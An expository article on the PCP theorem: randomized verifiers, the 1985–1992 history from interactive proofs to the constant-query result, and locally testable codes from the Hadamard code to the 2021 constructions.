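# The PCP theorem and checking a proof by reading only a few bits

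## What it means to check a proof by sampling it

The PCP theorem is a result in computational complexity theory, which studies how much time, memory and other resources problems require. PCP stands for "probabilistically checkable proof". Under the theorem, any proof that a computer can check quickly can be rewritten so that a checker who reads only a few randomly chosen bits will catch a false claim with high probability. The number of bits read does not grow with the length of the proof. Six computer scientists established this in two papers in 1992. Quanta Magazine's *How Computer Scientists Learned to Reinvent the Proof* illustrates the theorem with a restaurant bill for a million diners. A diner would ordinarily add it up line by line, but the bill can always be reformatted so that a handful of queries is enough to check it. The theorem also implies that for many optimization problems,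 even a nearly optimal solution is hard to find.

### Proofs that a computer can check quickly

Checking a proof involves two parties, a prover and a verifier. The prover writes the proof and may be dishonest. The verifier is an algorithm that looks at the claim and the proof, then accepts or rejects. It has to be efficient, which in complexity theory means that it runs in polynomial time. On a claim of n bits, it takes at most some fixed power of n steps, such as n² or n³. The prover's effort is unlimited.

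The class NP contains the kinds of claim for which this arrangement works. *CSE 533* (O'Donnell, 2005), a set of lecture notes on the theorem, defines a set of true claims as belonging to NP if some efficient verifier meets two conditions. The first, completeness, is that every true claim has a proof of polynomial length that the verifier accepts. The second, soundness, is that the verifier rejects every string offered as a proof of a false claim. Such a proof is also called a certificate. The ordinary verifier uses no randomness, reads the whole certificate and never makes a mistake.

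The standard example is 3SAT. Its claims are about formulas built from variables that can each be true or false. A clause joins at most three variables, or their negations, with "or", and the formula requires all its clauses to hold at once. Arora, in *How NP Got a New Definition*, a survey of the field, gives a small one:

(x₁ or not x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (x₄)

The claim is that the formula is satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of true or false to the variables makes every clause hold. The certificate is such an assignment, with one bit per variable. If x₁, x₂ and x₄ are true and x₃ is false, each clause contains a true literal, so the verifier accepts. Changing x₂ to false makes the second clause fail, while the other two still hold.

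A formula with four variables has only sixteen possible assignments, so nobody needs a certificate. With 300 variables, the number grows to about 10⁹⁰, but checking one proposed assignment still takes a single pass through the formula. No known algorithm decides quickly, for every formula, whether a satisfying assignment exists. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists. This is the conjecture P ≠ NP, where P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time without a prover's help.

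3SAT is NP-complete, meaning that every other problem in NP translates into it. Madhu Sudan's review article *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs* applies this to mathematics. For any assertion A and any length N, there is a 3SAT formula, of length polynomial in N, that is satisfiable if and only if A has a formal proof of length at most N. A method for checking 3SAT certificates can therefore be used to check formal proofs of any assertion.

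Such translations can produce a proof that looks nothing like a mathematical argument. *On Dinur's Proof of the PCP Theorem* (Radhakrishnan and Sudan, 2006) describes an example from the cryptographer Joe Kilian. Given the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open conjecture about the prime numbers, and a limit of 10,000 pages, a computer can quickly produce three whole numbers N, L and U such that the hypothesis has a proof within the limit if and only if N has a divisor between L and U. The three numbers might fill a million pages. A proof in this format is a single number, and checking it takes a division and two comparisons, but it is as valid as a conventional proof. Since a proof can take many formats, it makes sense to look for one that a verifier could check by sampling.

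### Why sampling an ordinary proof fails

Suppose that a proof has 10,000 lines and exactly one of them is wrong. A reader who picks 30 lines at random finds the bad one with probability 30/10,000, or 0.3%. For an even chance of finding it, the reader must check 5,000 lines, half the proof. Proofs with a single error do occur. Sudan points to the familiar "proofs" that 1 = 2, in which only one hidden step is wrong.

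A 3SAT certificate does a little better, because a bad assignment fails some clause, and the three bits in that clause are enough to demonstrate the error. The verifier still has to find that clause. *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs* considers a verifier that picks one clause at random and reads only the variables in it. If the formula is unsatisfiable, every assignment breaks at least one of its m clauses, so the verifier catches the error with probability at least 1/m. For many unsatisfiable formulas, some assignment breaks only one clause, and the probability is then only 1/m. With 10,000 clauses, the verifier would have to draw about 6,900 times, with possible repeats, to have an even chance of finding the broken clause.

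The rewritten proof needs redundancy that a cheating prover cannot leave out without the sample revealing the omission. Copying an erroneous line throughout the proof would let a sampler find it, but the prover writes the proof and, as Arora observes, can include that line only once. The constructions get this redundancy from error-correcting codes, which encode any two different messages as strings that differ in a large fraction of places.

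The sampling also has to be random. If the verifier always read the same few positions, a prover could fill them with whatever the verifier accepts and put anything elsewhere. More generally, if a verifier tosses no coins and reads only a constant number q of bits, those bits can take only 2^q combinations of values. A computer could try them all and see whether any leads to acceptance, without needing a prover. If the verifier were also sound, every problem in NP would be solvable in polynomial time.

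### The randomized verifier

*Probabilistic Checking of Proofs* (Arora and Safra, 1998), the journal version of one of the two 1992 papers, defined the model that the field has used since. The verifier first reads the claim x, which is n bits long, and tosses r coins. From the claim and the coins it computes a list of q positions in the proof. It reads the bits at those positions, counting each bit read as one query, and then accepts or rejects. The verifier has random access to the proof, so it can read bit 5,000,000 without reading the bits before it. It is also nonadaptive, meaning that it chooses all its positions before it reads any bits of the proof.

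V^π(x) = 1 means that the verifier accepts claim x after sampling the proof string π. In their standard textbook *Computational Complexity*, Arora and Barak state the two conditions as follows.

Completeness: if x is true, there is a proof π with Pr[V^π(x) = 1] = 1.

Soundness: if x is false, then for every string π, Pr[V^π(x) = 1] ≤ 1/2.

The verifier accepts a correct proof of a true claim whichever random bits it uses, so a single rejection shows that the claim is false or the proof is flawed. An acceptance is weaker evidence, because the verifier may accept a false claim up to half the time.

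The probability in both lines is taken only over the verifier's coin tosses. Radhakrishnan and Sudan stress that the definition assumes no distribution over theorems or proofs. Soundness has to hold for every false claim and every string, including a string designed by a prover who knows the verifier's program in full. The prover's only disadvantage is having to fix the string before the verifier tosses its coins.

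In an example from Arora and Barak, the verifier reads only one bit of the proof. A graph is a set of points, some of which are joined by lines, and two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points of one can turn it into the other. The claim is that two given graphs G₀ and G₁, each with n points, are not isomorphic. The proof is a table with one bit for every graph H on n points. The bit is 0 if H is a renaming of G₀, 1 if it is a renaming of G₁, and either value if it is neither. The verifier picks G₀ or G₁ by a coin toss, shuffles the names of its points at random, looks up the resulting graph in the table, and accepts if the bit matches the graph it picked. If the claim is true, the correct table always passes. If the claim is false, the shuffled graph is equally likely to have come from G₀ or G₁, so the bit matches the verifier's pick half the time, whatever the table contains.

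One bit is enough there, but the table is enormous. For n = 10, the verifier's random choices have 2 × 10! possible outcomes, so it might read any of up to 7.3 million entries. For n = 20, the figure is about 5 × 10¹⁸. A low number of queries is little use if the proof is too long to write down, so the definition includes the number of coins as well as the number of queries.

### The class PCP[r, q] and the theorem

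Arora and Safra gave the name PCP[r(n), q(n)] to the class of all problems that have a verifier of this kind which tosses at most a constant multiple of r(n) coins and makes at most a constant multiple of q(n) queries. The usual notation for "at most a constant multiple of" is a capital O. Ordinary checking fits into the scheme as the case with no coins and a polynomial number of queries, so by definition NP = PCP[0, poly(n)]. The PCP theorem is the statement that the same class has a very different description:

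NP = PCP[O(log n), O(1)]

Arora and Safra proved a version in which the number of queries grew, but more slowly than the logarithm of n. Arora, Lund, Motwani and colleagues reduced the number to a constant in *Proof verification and the hardness of approximation problems* (1998), whose first version also dates from 1992.

The left side, NP, contains every kind of claim that an ordinary verifier can check from a short certificate. On the right, O(log n) limits the coin tosses: when the length of the claim doubles, the verifier needs only a fixed number of extra tosses. O(1) limits the queries to a number that does not depend on n, so a claim of a billion bits needs no more queries than a claim of a thousand. The same number works for all of NP, because a verifier can first translate its claim into 3SAT.

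One half of the equation is easy to prove. An ordinary verifier can simulate a verifier that uses O(log n) coins by running it on every outcome of the coins and accepting only if all the runs accept. This takes polynomial time because the number of outcomes is polynomial. The other half, that every problem in NP has a verifier with so few coins and queries, is the main content of the theorem, and Arora and Barak single out soundness as the most difficult part of it.

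A constant number of bits can still be large. Radhakrishnan and Sudan report an estimate of about a million bits for the first construction, with an error of one half. Johan Håstad later reduced the number to essentially three, with an error only slightly above one half.

### Why the number of coins limits the length of the proof

For each outcome of its coin flips, the verifier reads at most q positions in the proof. With r coins there are 2^r outcomes, so the verifier can read at most q × 2^r positions across all outcomes. The prover can leave out any other bits, since the verifier would never read them.

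If r is c·log₂ n for some constant c, then 2^r is n^c, and the proof has at most q × n^c bits, which is polynomial in n. For example, if the claim is 1,024 bits long and the verifier tosses 3·log₂ n = 30 coins, the coins have about 1.07 billion possible outcomes. With three queries for each outcome, the proof needs at most about 3.2 billion bits, which is long for such a short claim but fits on an ordinary disk. If the verifier tossed 1,024 coins instead, the bound would have 309 digits.

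Radhakrishnan and Sudan note that a verifier making few queries must toss a number of coins at least logarithmic in the length of the proof, because with many fewer it could never reach most of the bits.

### Lowering the error by repetition

The verifier can reduce an error of one half by running again on the same proof with fresh coins and rejecting if any run rejects. The runs are independent because each uses fresh coins and the proof is a fixed string, which cannot change in response to what the verifier has already read. If a false claim passes one run with probability at most 1/2, it passes seven with probability at most (1/2)⁷ = 1/128. Seven runs use seven times as many coins and queries, so the number of queries is still constant. With about three queries to a run, reading some 300 bits reduces the error to 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the figure that Arora gives. The verifier still always accepts a correct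 proof of a true claim, because such a proof passes every run.

The value 1/2 in the definition is therefore a convention. A verifier that caught false claims only 1% of the time would do as well, since 69 runs bring the error below one half. But the chance of catching a false claim must stay above some fixed positive number however long the claim becomes. The one-clause test for 3SAT doesn't meet this requirement, because its chance can shrink as 1/m for a formula with m clauses. The verifier then needs about m draws to bring the error below one half.

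### The proof needs a new format, and the verifier still reads the claim

This method does not work on a proof as a mathematician or programmer would normally write it. Someone must first convert the proof into the special format, and the verifier samples only the converted version. O'Donnell notes that a computer can do the conversion in polynomial time, starting from the standard certificate, such as a satisfying assignment of a 3SAT formula. But Arora warns journal editors that the original proof must be written in an axiomatic system such as Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, "since computers do not understand English".

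The verifier also has to read the whole claim, which takes time at least proportional to n, and do further polynomial-time work on it before making its first query. O'Donnell points out that this work alone may take longer than checking the ordinary certificate. The theorem reduces the number of times the verifier queries the proof.

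## How the theorem was found, 1985 to 1992

The PCP theorem came out of research on interactive proofs, in which the verifier questions the prover instead of reading a finished text. Over seven years, researchers worked out how much such questioning can establish, turned the prover's answers into a written string, and reduced the number of bits the verifier must read from it.

### Interactive proofs

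Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff published the definition of an interactive proof in 1985. The prover and the verifier exchange messages over a polynomial number of rounds, and the verifier tosses coins to choose its questions. Completeness and soundness are still required, but soundness must now hold against every prover instead of every proof string. In *A history of the PCP Theorem*, O'Donnell says the definition was modelled on students questioning a lecturer, and he repeats a story that three conferences rejected earlier drafts of the paper. He wrote this history as notes for a course and warns that it probably contains inaccuracies.

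László Babai arrived at almost the same idea independently and presented it at the same conference. He wanted short proofs of certain facts about groups of matrices. He and Endre Szemerédi had needed an unproven hypothesis for these, and randomness and interaction let him avoid it. In his version the prover is the wizard Merlin, the verifier is King Arthur, and Merlin sees Arthur's coin tosses, whereas Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff let the verifier keep its coins secret. Goldwasser and Michael Sipser showed in 1986 that the same claims can be proved in both versions, so researchers treat them as one class, IP.

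The first interactive proofs were for problems known to be in NP, or that Babai suspected were. Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson then found an interactive proof for graph non-isomorphism, a problem for which people had long sought short certificates without success. Their proof is the one-bit test from the previous section, with a prover answering the verifier's questions in place of the table. The table lists an honest prover's answer to every question the verifier might ask.

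### From two provers to a written proof

In 1988, Michael Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Joe Kilian and Wigderson let the verifier question several provers who cannot communicate with each other. They did this for cryptography, where they wanted proofs that reveal nothing except that the claim is true and that don't rely on unproven assumptions about codes and ciphers. They also showed that two provers can do whatever a larger number can. The class of claims provable this way is called MIP.

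Unlike a written proof, a single prover can fit each answer to the questions it has already heard. Also in 1988, Lance Fortnow, John Rompel and Sipser showed that a verifier can remove this advantage by using separated provers, and that MIP is exactly the class of claims that a randomized verifier can check against a fixed string. Babai, Fortnow and Lund set out the argument in both directions in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*.

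Suppose a verifier reads 100 bits of a written proof. With two provers, it can instead ask Prover 1 for all 100 bits, pick one of those positions at random, and ask Prover 2 for the same bit. Prover 2 sees only that one question, so its possible answers form a fixed table. If any of Prover 1's answers differ from the table, the verifier catches a mismatch with probability at least 1/100. Otherwise, the verifier has in effect read bits from a fixed string, so the soundness of the original test applies. After 1,000 repetitions, cheating provers escape detection with probability about 1 in 23,000.

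Conversely, a string can replace any number of provers. The string lists each prover's next answer for every conversation that prover might have had so far. It is exponentially long, but the verifier needs only a few entries and can find each one by its address. An address in a string of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ bits takes only 1,000 bits. In later notation, MIP is PCP[poly(n), poly(n)].

### The winter of 1989

Few people expected these classes to be large. Babai had conjectured that interactive proofs with any number of rounds could prove nothing that two rounds could not. There was also formal evidence that the classes might not include all of coNP, which contains claims such as "this formula has no satisfying assignment", for which nobody knows short certificates. Fortnow and Sipser constructed an oracle, a source of answers that every party can consult but not look into. They showed that when the prover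 and the verifier both have access to this oracle, interactive proofs do not cover all of coNP. With Rompel, they showed that this also holds for multiple provers with the same oracle.

An argument relativizes if it still holds when every party has access to the same arbitrary oracle. No such argument could show that every problem in coNP has an interactive proof, and O'Donnell writes that a proof would have needed a technique new to complexity theory. In his April 1990 account, *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction*, Babai calls this an "emotional barrier".

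On 27 November 1989, Noam Nisan e-mailed some colleagues a proof that multiple provers can convince a verifier of the value of a permanent. The permanent of a matrix is the sum that defines its determinant, with every minus sign changed to a plus. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), it is ad + bc. Determinants are easy to compute, but nobody knows an efficient way to compute permanents. Leslie Valiant had shown that counting the satisfying assignments of a formula can be reduced to computing a permanent. A verifier that can confirm the value of a permanent can therefore confirm that a formula has no satisfying assignments, and so can handle every problem in coNP. Seinosuke Toda had proved earlier in 1989 that such counting is at least as hard as a hierarchy of problems above NP.

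Nisan's approach owed much to research on checking computer programs. Richard Lipton had shown how to turn a program that computes permanents correctly for almost all matrices into one that is correct, with high probability, for every matrix. His method runs the original program on randomly chosen matrices and uses the results to reconstruct the permanent of the given matrix.

The result held despite the oracle of Fortnow and Sipser, so it did not relativize. That oracle had originally been evidence against a single prover, so perhaps a single prover could also handle the permanent. Fortnow worked on this in Chicago with Carsten Lund and Howard Karloff, and on 13 December he e-mailed a few dozen colleagues a single-prover protocol. Nisan became a co-author. In the protocol, the prover states the permanent of a large matrix, and each round replaces that statement with one about a smaller matrix.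 A prover who starts with a false value must almost certainly keep stating false values until the matrix has a single entry, when the verifier can see that the value is false.

Researchers already knew that IP lies inside PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The new question was whether IP covers all of PSPACE. Babai thought more than a dozen people might be working on it, and all of them knew that the first e-mail announcement would end the race. Adi Shamir sent it from Israel on 26 December, under the subject line "IP=PSPACE". Two days later, Jin-yi Cai announced that multiple provers could carry out these protocols in one round.

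The last message in the series, sent on 17 January 1990, announced a twenty-page paper by Babai, Fortnow and Lund proving that MIP = NEXP. NEXP is the counterpart of NP in which certificates may be exponentially long. Some problems in NEXP provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so Babai and colleagues could say that provably intractable problems had efficient proof systems for the first time. Nobody can say the same of IP, because nobody has ruled out that P = PSPACE.

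Babai also worried about who had been able to take part. The mailing lists did not include Toda, anyone in Eastern Europe, or the Soviet mathematician Alexander Razborov, and Hungary, Babai's own country, got e-mail only in March 1990. Credit was also hard to assign, because each step towards IP = PSPACE was fairly small. Babai thought Nisan probably had no competitors in November and might have found much of the rest himself if he had kept quiet.

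### Scaling down to NP

Because multiple provers are equivalent to a fixed string, MIP = NEXP is also a theorem about written proofs. A certificate of exponential length can be rewritten so that a randomized verifier can check it in polynomial time. If the certificate has 2ⁿ bits, this time is polylogarithmic in the certificate's length, meaning at most a fixed power of its logarithm, n. The direct analogue for NP is impossible. NP certificates have polynomial length, so the verifier would have to run in time polylogarithmic in n, but reading the claim alone takes n steps.

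Two groups found ways around this in 1991. Babai, Fortnow, Leonid Levin and Mario Szegedy changed the model by requiring the claim itself to arrive in an error-correcting code. The verifier could then sample the claim as well as the proof, and the whole check could run in polylogarithmic time. They called these proofs "transparent". Uriel Feige, Goldwasser, László Lovász, Shmuel Safra and Szegedy kept the original model and allowed the verifier polynomial time, but reduced both the number of coins it tossed and the number of bits it read to O(log n · log log n).

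The second approach led to the PCP theorem, but this first version did not describe NP exactly. A verifier that tosses log n · log log n coins has n^(log log n) possible outcomes, which eventually exceeds any fixed power of n. The proof could therefore be longer than NP allows a certificate to be, and the class of claims with such verifiers contained NP but might have been larger.

The same paper connected proof checking to approximation, a link that no one had foreseen when interactive proofs were invented, as Moshkovitz remarks in *The Tale of the PCP Theorem*. A clique is a set of points in a graph, all joined to each other. Feige and his co-authors showed that if a polynomial-time algorithm could always approximate the size of the largest clique to within a constant factor, then every problem in NP would have an algorithm running in time n^O(log log n). Few researchers believe such algorithms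 exist. A verifier that used fewer coins and queries would strengthen the conclusion, so people working on optimization now had a reason to care about the parameters of proof checking.

Anne Condon had made a similar connection slightly earlier. Her verifiers had very little memory and could read the proof only from beginning to end. She used them to show that MAX-WORD, a problem about products of matrices, has no constant-factor approximation algorithm unless P = NP. O'Donnell credits her with the first link between interactive proofs and the hardness of approximation. Her result got little attention, and limiting a verifier's memory proved less fruitful than limiting its coin tosses and queries.

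### The two papers of 1992

Early in 1992, Sanjeev Arora and Safra reduced the number of coins to O(log n), which makes the proof polynomially long and gives an exact description of NP. Their main theorem also uses O(log n) queries. They showed that the two quantities cannot both fall below log n unless P equals NP, but a refinement in the same paper lowered the queries alone to (log n)^(0.5+ε), for any fixed ε above zero. Their new technique was composition, which uses a second checkable proof to check the first verifier's decision, so that the verifier reads fewer bits. After the draft began to circulate, Arora, Safra, Rajeev Motwani, Madhu Sudan and Szegedy noticed that the same methods give about (log log n)² queries. O'Donnell suspects that nobody ever wrote this result up.

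Arora, Lund, Motwani, Sudan and Szegedy then reduced the number of bits read to a constant, in a construction that Beame and Sabharwal (2004) outline in *The PCP Theorem*. It combines two verifiers. The outer one tosses O(log n) coins and reads (log n)^c bits, for some constant c. The five researchers built the inner one, which reads a constant number of bits but tosses about m² coins on a claim of m bits. If it were used on the whole claim, the proof could have around 2^(m²) bits, which is far too long. But once the outer verifier has tossed its coins and chosen its positions, the inner one only has to check a condition on (log n)^c bits, and on a claim that small, m² is only a power of log n. Composing the two gives a verifier that reads a constant number of bits and tosses polylogarithmically many coins. A second composition, with this new verifier as the inner one, reduces the coins to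 log n plus a power of log log n, which is still O(log n).

| Result | Coins tossed | Bits read |
|---|---|---|
| Babai, Fortnow, Levin and Szegedy, 1991 | polylog n | polylog n |
| Feige, Goldwasser, Lovász, Safra and Szegedy, 1991 | log n · log log n | log n · log log n |
| Arora and Safra, 1992, main theorem | log n | log n |
| Arora and Safra, 1992, refinement | log n | (log n)^(0.5+ε) |
| Arora, Motwani, Safra, Sudan and Szegedy, 1992, unpublished | log n | (log log n)² |
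| Arora, Lund, Motwani, Sudan and Szegedy, 1992 | log n | constant |

All entries omit constant factors, and "polylog n" stands for some fixed power of log n. The first row is implicit in the 1991 paper, which measured the verifier's running time. Beame and Sabharwal give a sharper version, in which the verifier flips log n coins and reads (log n)³ bits.

The table describes growth for very large n, and the order can be different at ordinary sizes. For a claim of about a million bits, log n is about 20, its square root is about 4.5, and (log log n)² is about 19. The final constant, about a million in the first construction, is larger than any of these values, but it does not grow with n.

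### Credit and publicity

The theorem is credited to both 1992 papers because, as Arora explains, the second relied heavily on the first, which was still unpublished. The definition combines parts from earlier work. Sudan (1998), in *Probabilistic Verification of Proofs*, traces the randomized verifier to the two papers of 1985, the fixed string to Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser, and the idea of counting coin tosses and queries to Feige and his co-authors. Arora and Safra put these parts together, and the abbreviation seems to have been Safra's idea. PCP is also a recreational drug. According to Moshkovitz, Safra says that police once wrongly suspected him and his friends of running a PCP laboratory, and that he then felt they might as well run one.

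The New York Times reported the result on 7 April 1992 under the headline "New Short Cut Found for Long Math Proofs", six months before both papers appeared at the same conference. In 2001 they shared the Gödel Prize, a major award in theoretical computer science, with the 1991 paper on cliques.

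## Why errors must be spread: codes that can be tested locally

The constructions of 1991 and 1992 all begin by rewriting an ordinary certificate in an error-correcting code, because a false certificate may otherwise be wrong in only one place. An assignment that violates only one clause out of a million passes the one-clause test all but one time in a million. The standard translation of a computation into 3SAT produces formulas with this weakness. Their satisfying assignments are transcripts of the computation, and Arora points out that almost all the clauses are easy to satisfy, because a single wrong bit makes a transcript invalid but leaves nearly all the rest correct.

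### What soundness demands

Each outcome of the verifier's coin tosses determines one check, a condition on a few bits of the proof. Soundness with an error of one half means that when the claim is false, every string a prover could supply fails at least half of these checks. With 30 coin tosses there are about 1.07 billion checks, so roughly 537 million or more fail.

The proof format must therefore spread errors out. The prover can write any string, so the designer has to choose the checks so that no string's failures are confined to a small part of the proof.

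### Rate and distance

An error-correcting code turns each message of k bits into a longer string of n bits, the codeword. The distance between two strings is the number of positions in which they differ, and the distance of a code is the smallest distance between any two of its codewords. The relative distance of a code is its distance divided by n. The rate of the code is k/n, so a code of rate 1/2 doubles the length of the message.

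Engineers use codes to send messages over noisy channels. If the noise corrupts fewer positions than half the code's distance, only one codeword is close enough to be the original, so the receiver can recover the message. For a code with relative distance 1/2, the receiver can do this whenever fewer than a quarter of the positions are corrupted.

Copying a message several times is also a code, but a poor one. If a sender writes a k-bit message t times, two messages that differ in one bit give codewords that differ in t of their kt positions, so the relative distance is 1/k however many copies there are. In a good code, the relative distance stays above a fixed constant for messages of any length, so changing one bit of the message changes at least that fraction of the codeword.

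Goldwasser, in *On the Work of Madhu Sudan*, compares rewriting a certificate to encoding a message, with a cheating prover in place of the noise. A classical decoder reads the whole word to recover the message, while the verifier only checks whether the word properly encodes a valid certificate, which it can do by reading a few bits.

### The Hadamard code on three bits

The Hadamard code is the simplest code that can be read this way. For a message a = a₁a₂a₃, the codeword lists the value of a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃x₃ for each of the eight possible strings x = x₁x₂x₃. All sums are modulo 2, so 1 + 1 = 0. The message 101 gives the function x₁ + x₃, and the message 100, which differs from it in one bit, gives x₁.

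| Position x | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codeword for 101 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Codeword for 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The messages differ in one bit, but the codewords 01011010 and 00001111 differ in four of their eight positions, those where x₃ is 1. The codewords of any two distinct messages of the same length also differ in half their positions. If the messages differ in bit i, the positions x can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only in xᵢ. The codewords agree at one position in each pair and disagree at the other, so the code's relative distance is exactly 1/2.

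This code can bring a single hidden error into view. Consider the claim that three equations have a common solution:

a₁ + a₂ = 1, a₂ + a₃ = 1, a₁ + a₃ = 1

The claim is false, because the left sides add up to 0 and the right sides to 1. The assignment 101 satisfies the first two equations and breaks only the third. In a system of a million equations, an assignment might also break only one, and a verifier that picked single equations would almost never find the broken one. The verifier can instead toss a coin for each equation and add up the equations whose coins land heads. If it selects a₁ + a₂ = 1 and a₁ + a₃ = 1, their sum is a₂ + a₃ = 0. The codeword already contains the value of a₂ + a₃ at position 011, and that value is 1, so the check fails.

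The summed equation is wrong whenever the selection includes an odd number of broken equations. This happens for exactly half of the coin outcomes, whether the assignment breaks one equation or thousands. Every codeword the prover could write therefore fails half of the checks, and each check reads one bit.

The method tosses a coin for every equation, which is far more than O(log n) coins, and the clauses of 3SAT are not linear equations, so a proof system for NP needs further ideas. The codeword is also enormous, because k bits of information take up 2^k bits, which Goldreich and Sudan name as the code's drawback in *Locally Testable Codes and PCPs of Almost-Linear Length*. An assignment to 300 variables would take about 2 × 10⁹⁰ bits. The 1992 construction could use the code because it did so in the inner verifier, where the claim is very small.

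### The linearity test

So far we have assumed that the prover writes a codeword. But a dishonest prover can fill the table with any eight bits, and only eight of the 256 possible strings are codewords. The verifier therefore has to test the table before relying on it.

Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld published a test for this in 1990, in work on checking computer programs. Write f(x) for the bit at position x. The verifier picks two positions x and y at random, adds them bit by bit to get a third position x + y, reads all three bits, and accepts if

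f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y).

Every codeword passes, because its entries are the values of a linear function. Suppose the prover takes the codeword for 101 and flips the bit at position 110, which gives 01011000. If the verifier picks x = 011 and y = 110, then x + y = 101. It reads 1, 0 and 0, and since 1 + 0 is not 0, it rejects. The verifier rejects for 18 of the 64 possible choices of x and y, or 28%.

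In general, let δ be the relative distance from the table to the nearest codeword, which is the fraction of positions where they differ. Arora gives the bound that the test rejects with probability at least δ/2, and a short calculation improves this to δ. For each linear function L, let c_L be the fraction of positions where the table agrees with L, minus the fraction where it disagrees. By Fourier analysis, the squares of the c_L add up to 1 for every table, and the test accepts with probability ½ + ½ Σ c_L³. If c is the largest of the c_L, the sum of the cubes is at most c times the sum of the squares, which is c. The nearest codeword gives the largest c_L, so c = 1 − 2δ. The test therefore accepts with probability at most ½ + ½(1 − 2δ) = 1 − δ. For the damaged table above, δ is 1/8, so the test is guaranteed to reject with probability at least 12.5%, and the actual probability is 28%.

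The bound does not depend on the size of the table. If a table differs from every codeword in at least 10% of its positions, 44 runs of the test detect this with probability above 99%. The 44 runs read 132 bits in total, whether the table has a thousand entries or 2³⁰⁰.

### Reading a damaged position correctly

A table that passes many runs is probably close to a codeword, but it need not be one. If only one of its 2³⁰⁰ bits is wrong, the test will almost never detect it, and the prover may have put that wrong bit where the verifier needs to read next.

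The verifier avoids this problem by computing the value at x from two random positions instead of reading it directly. It picks a random y, reads f(y) and f(x + y), and adds them. In an undamaged codeword, the sum equals f(x). Each of the two positions is individually equally likely to be any position in the table, so if a fraction δ of the table is wrong, each reading is wrong with probability δ. The chance that at least one is wrong is at most 2δ, so the sum is correct with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

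In the damaged table 01011000, the bit at 110 should be 1 but is 0. With y = 011, the verifier reads positions 011 and 101, finds 1 and 0, and recovers the correct value 1. Six of the eight choices of y succeed. The other two, 000 and 110, fail because they make the verifier read the damaged bit. Recovering the bit this way means the check on the summed equations takes two queries instead of one. Lipton's method for repairing programs that compute permanents, which Nisan built on in 1989, uses the same idea.

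### Distance does not make a code testable

Other codes also have tests of this kind, and researchers call them locally testable codes. *Locally Testable Codes with constant rate, distance, and locality* (Dinur, Evra and colleagues, 2021) defines them by two constants, q and κ. The tester reads at most q bits of a word. It always accepts a codeword and rejects any other word with probability at least κ times the word's relative distance from the code. For the Hadamard code, q is 3 and κ is 1. Goldreich and Sudan also define a weaker version, in which the tester need not reject words whose relative distance from the code shrinks to zero as the code grows.

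Local testing is interesting only for codes with many codewords that are far apart. Some useless codes are trivial to test. If every string is a codeword, the tester can accept without reading anything, and if there is only one codeword, the tester can compare the string with it at one random position. Testable codes might also have practical uses. Daniel Spielman suggested in his doctoral thesis that a receiver could check a few bits of a signal and ask for it again before wasting time on decoding. He added that the rate of every testable code then known approached zero.

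Codes with a good rate and a large distance had existed since the middle of the twentieth century. Each of Robert Gallager's low-density codes, from the 1960s, consists of all strings that satisfy a list of parity checks, each requiring a small set of bits to have an even sum. These codes look testable because a tester could pick one check at random and read its few bits.

Cohen, Leigh and colleagues (2026), in *Good Quantum Locally Testable Codes from Lossless Cubical Complexes*, use a thought experiment to explain why a low-density code with large distance need not be locally testable. Take such a code with a million parity checks, none of which follows from the others, and delete one check. The number of codewords doubles, but for the codes they consider the distance stays essentially the same, so each new codeword is far from every old one. Yet each new codeword violates only the deleted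 check, so a tester for the original code that picks a random check finds the fault one time in a million, just as a tester that picks a random clause rarely finds a single broken one.

Even the best tester for a random low-density code must make a number of queries proportional to the code's length, according to a 2005 proof cited by Dinur and colleagues. Eli Ben-Sasson and four co-authors proved in 2010 that locally testable codes need substantial redundancy among their checks. The checks must also be sparse, since every locally testable code is a low-density code, but Dinur, Evra and colleagues note in *Good Locally Testable Codes* (2022) that the converse is false.

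The Hadamard code is highly redundant. It encodes a ten-bit message as a 1,024-bit codeword, and 1,014 well-chosen parity checks are enough to define the code, but the linearity test draws on 174,252 different checks. Every bit except the one at position zero appears in 511 checks on three distinct bits, so hundreds of checks can detect an error in that bit.

### The codes of 2021

The Hadamard code can be tested locally, but its length is exponential in the message length k. Codes built from low-degree polynomials also have local tests, and their length is only a power of k. Goldreich and Sudan reduced the length to k^(1+o(1)), where the o(1) term shrinks to zero as k grows, and Irit Dinur later reached k times a power of log k. Whether the length could be a constant multiple of k remained open, and according to Dinur and colleagues, experts went back and forth on whether such codes were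 likely to exist.

Two groups independently constructed such codes in 2021. Dinur, Shai Evra, Ron Livne, Alexander Lubotzky and Shahar Mozes proved that for every rate between 0 and 1, there is an infinite family of codes with that rate, constant relative distance and a tester that makes a constant number of queries. At rate 1/2, a million-bit message is encoded in two million bits, while the Hadamard code would need 2^1,000,000 bits.

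Dinur and colleagues started from the expander code, which places one bit on each edge of a graph and requires the bits around every vertex to form a codeword of a small fixed code. Expander codes have large distance but typically cannot be tested locally, for the reason given in the thought experiment. Dinur and colleagues placed the bits on squares instead. The vertices of their structure are the elements of a group, a set with a multiplication in which the order of the factors may matter. One edge joins an element g to ag, its product with a on the left, and another joins g to gb, its product with b on the right. Multiplying ag by b on the right or gb by a on the left gives agb, so g, ag, gb and agb form a square. If there are d choices for a and d for b, each vertex touches d² squares, whose bits form a table with d rows and d columns. In a codeword, every row and column of each table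 belongs to a small fixed code. The tester picks a random vertex, reads its d² bits and checks the rows and columns. Since d is fixed, the number of queries is constant.

The tables supply the redundancy. In the simplest case, every row and every column of a three-by-three table must have an even sum, which gives six checks. The row sums and the column sums add up to the same total, so if five checks hold, the sixth does too. An error therefore cannot violate only one check, as the error in the thought experiment did. To extend this property from the tables to the whole code, the proof uses the graph's expansion, which means that every small set of vertices has many edges leading out of it.

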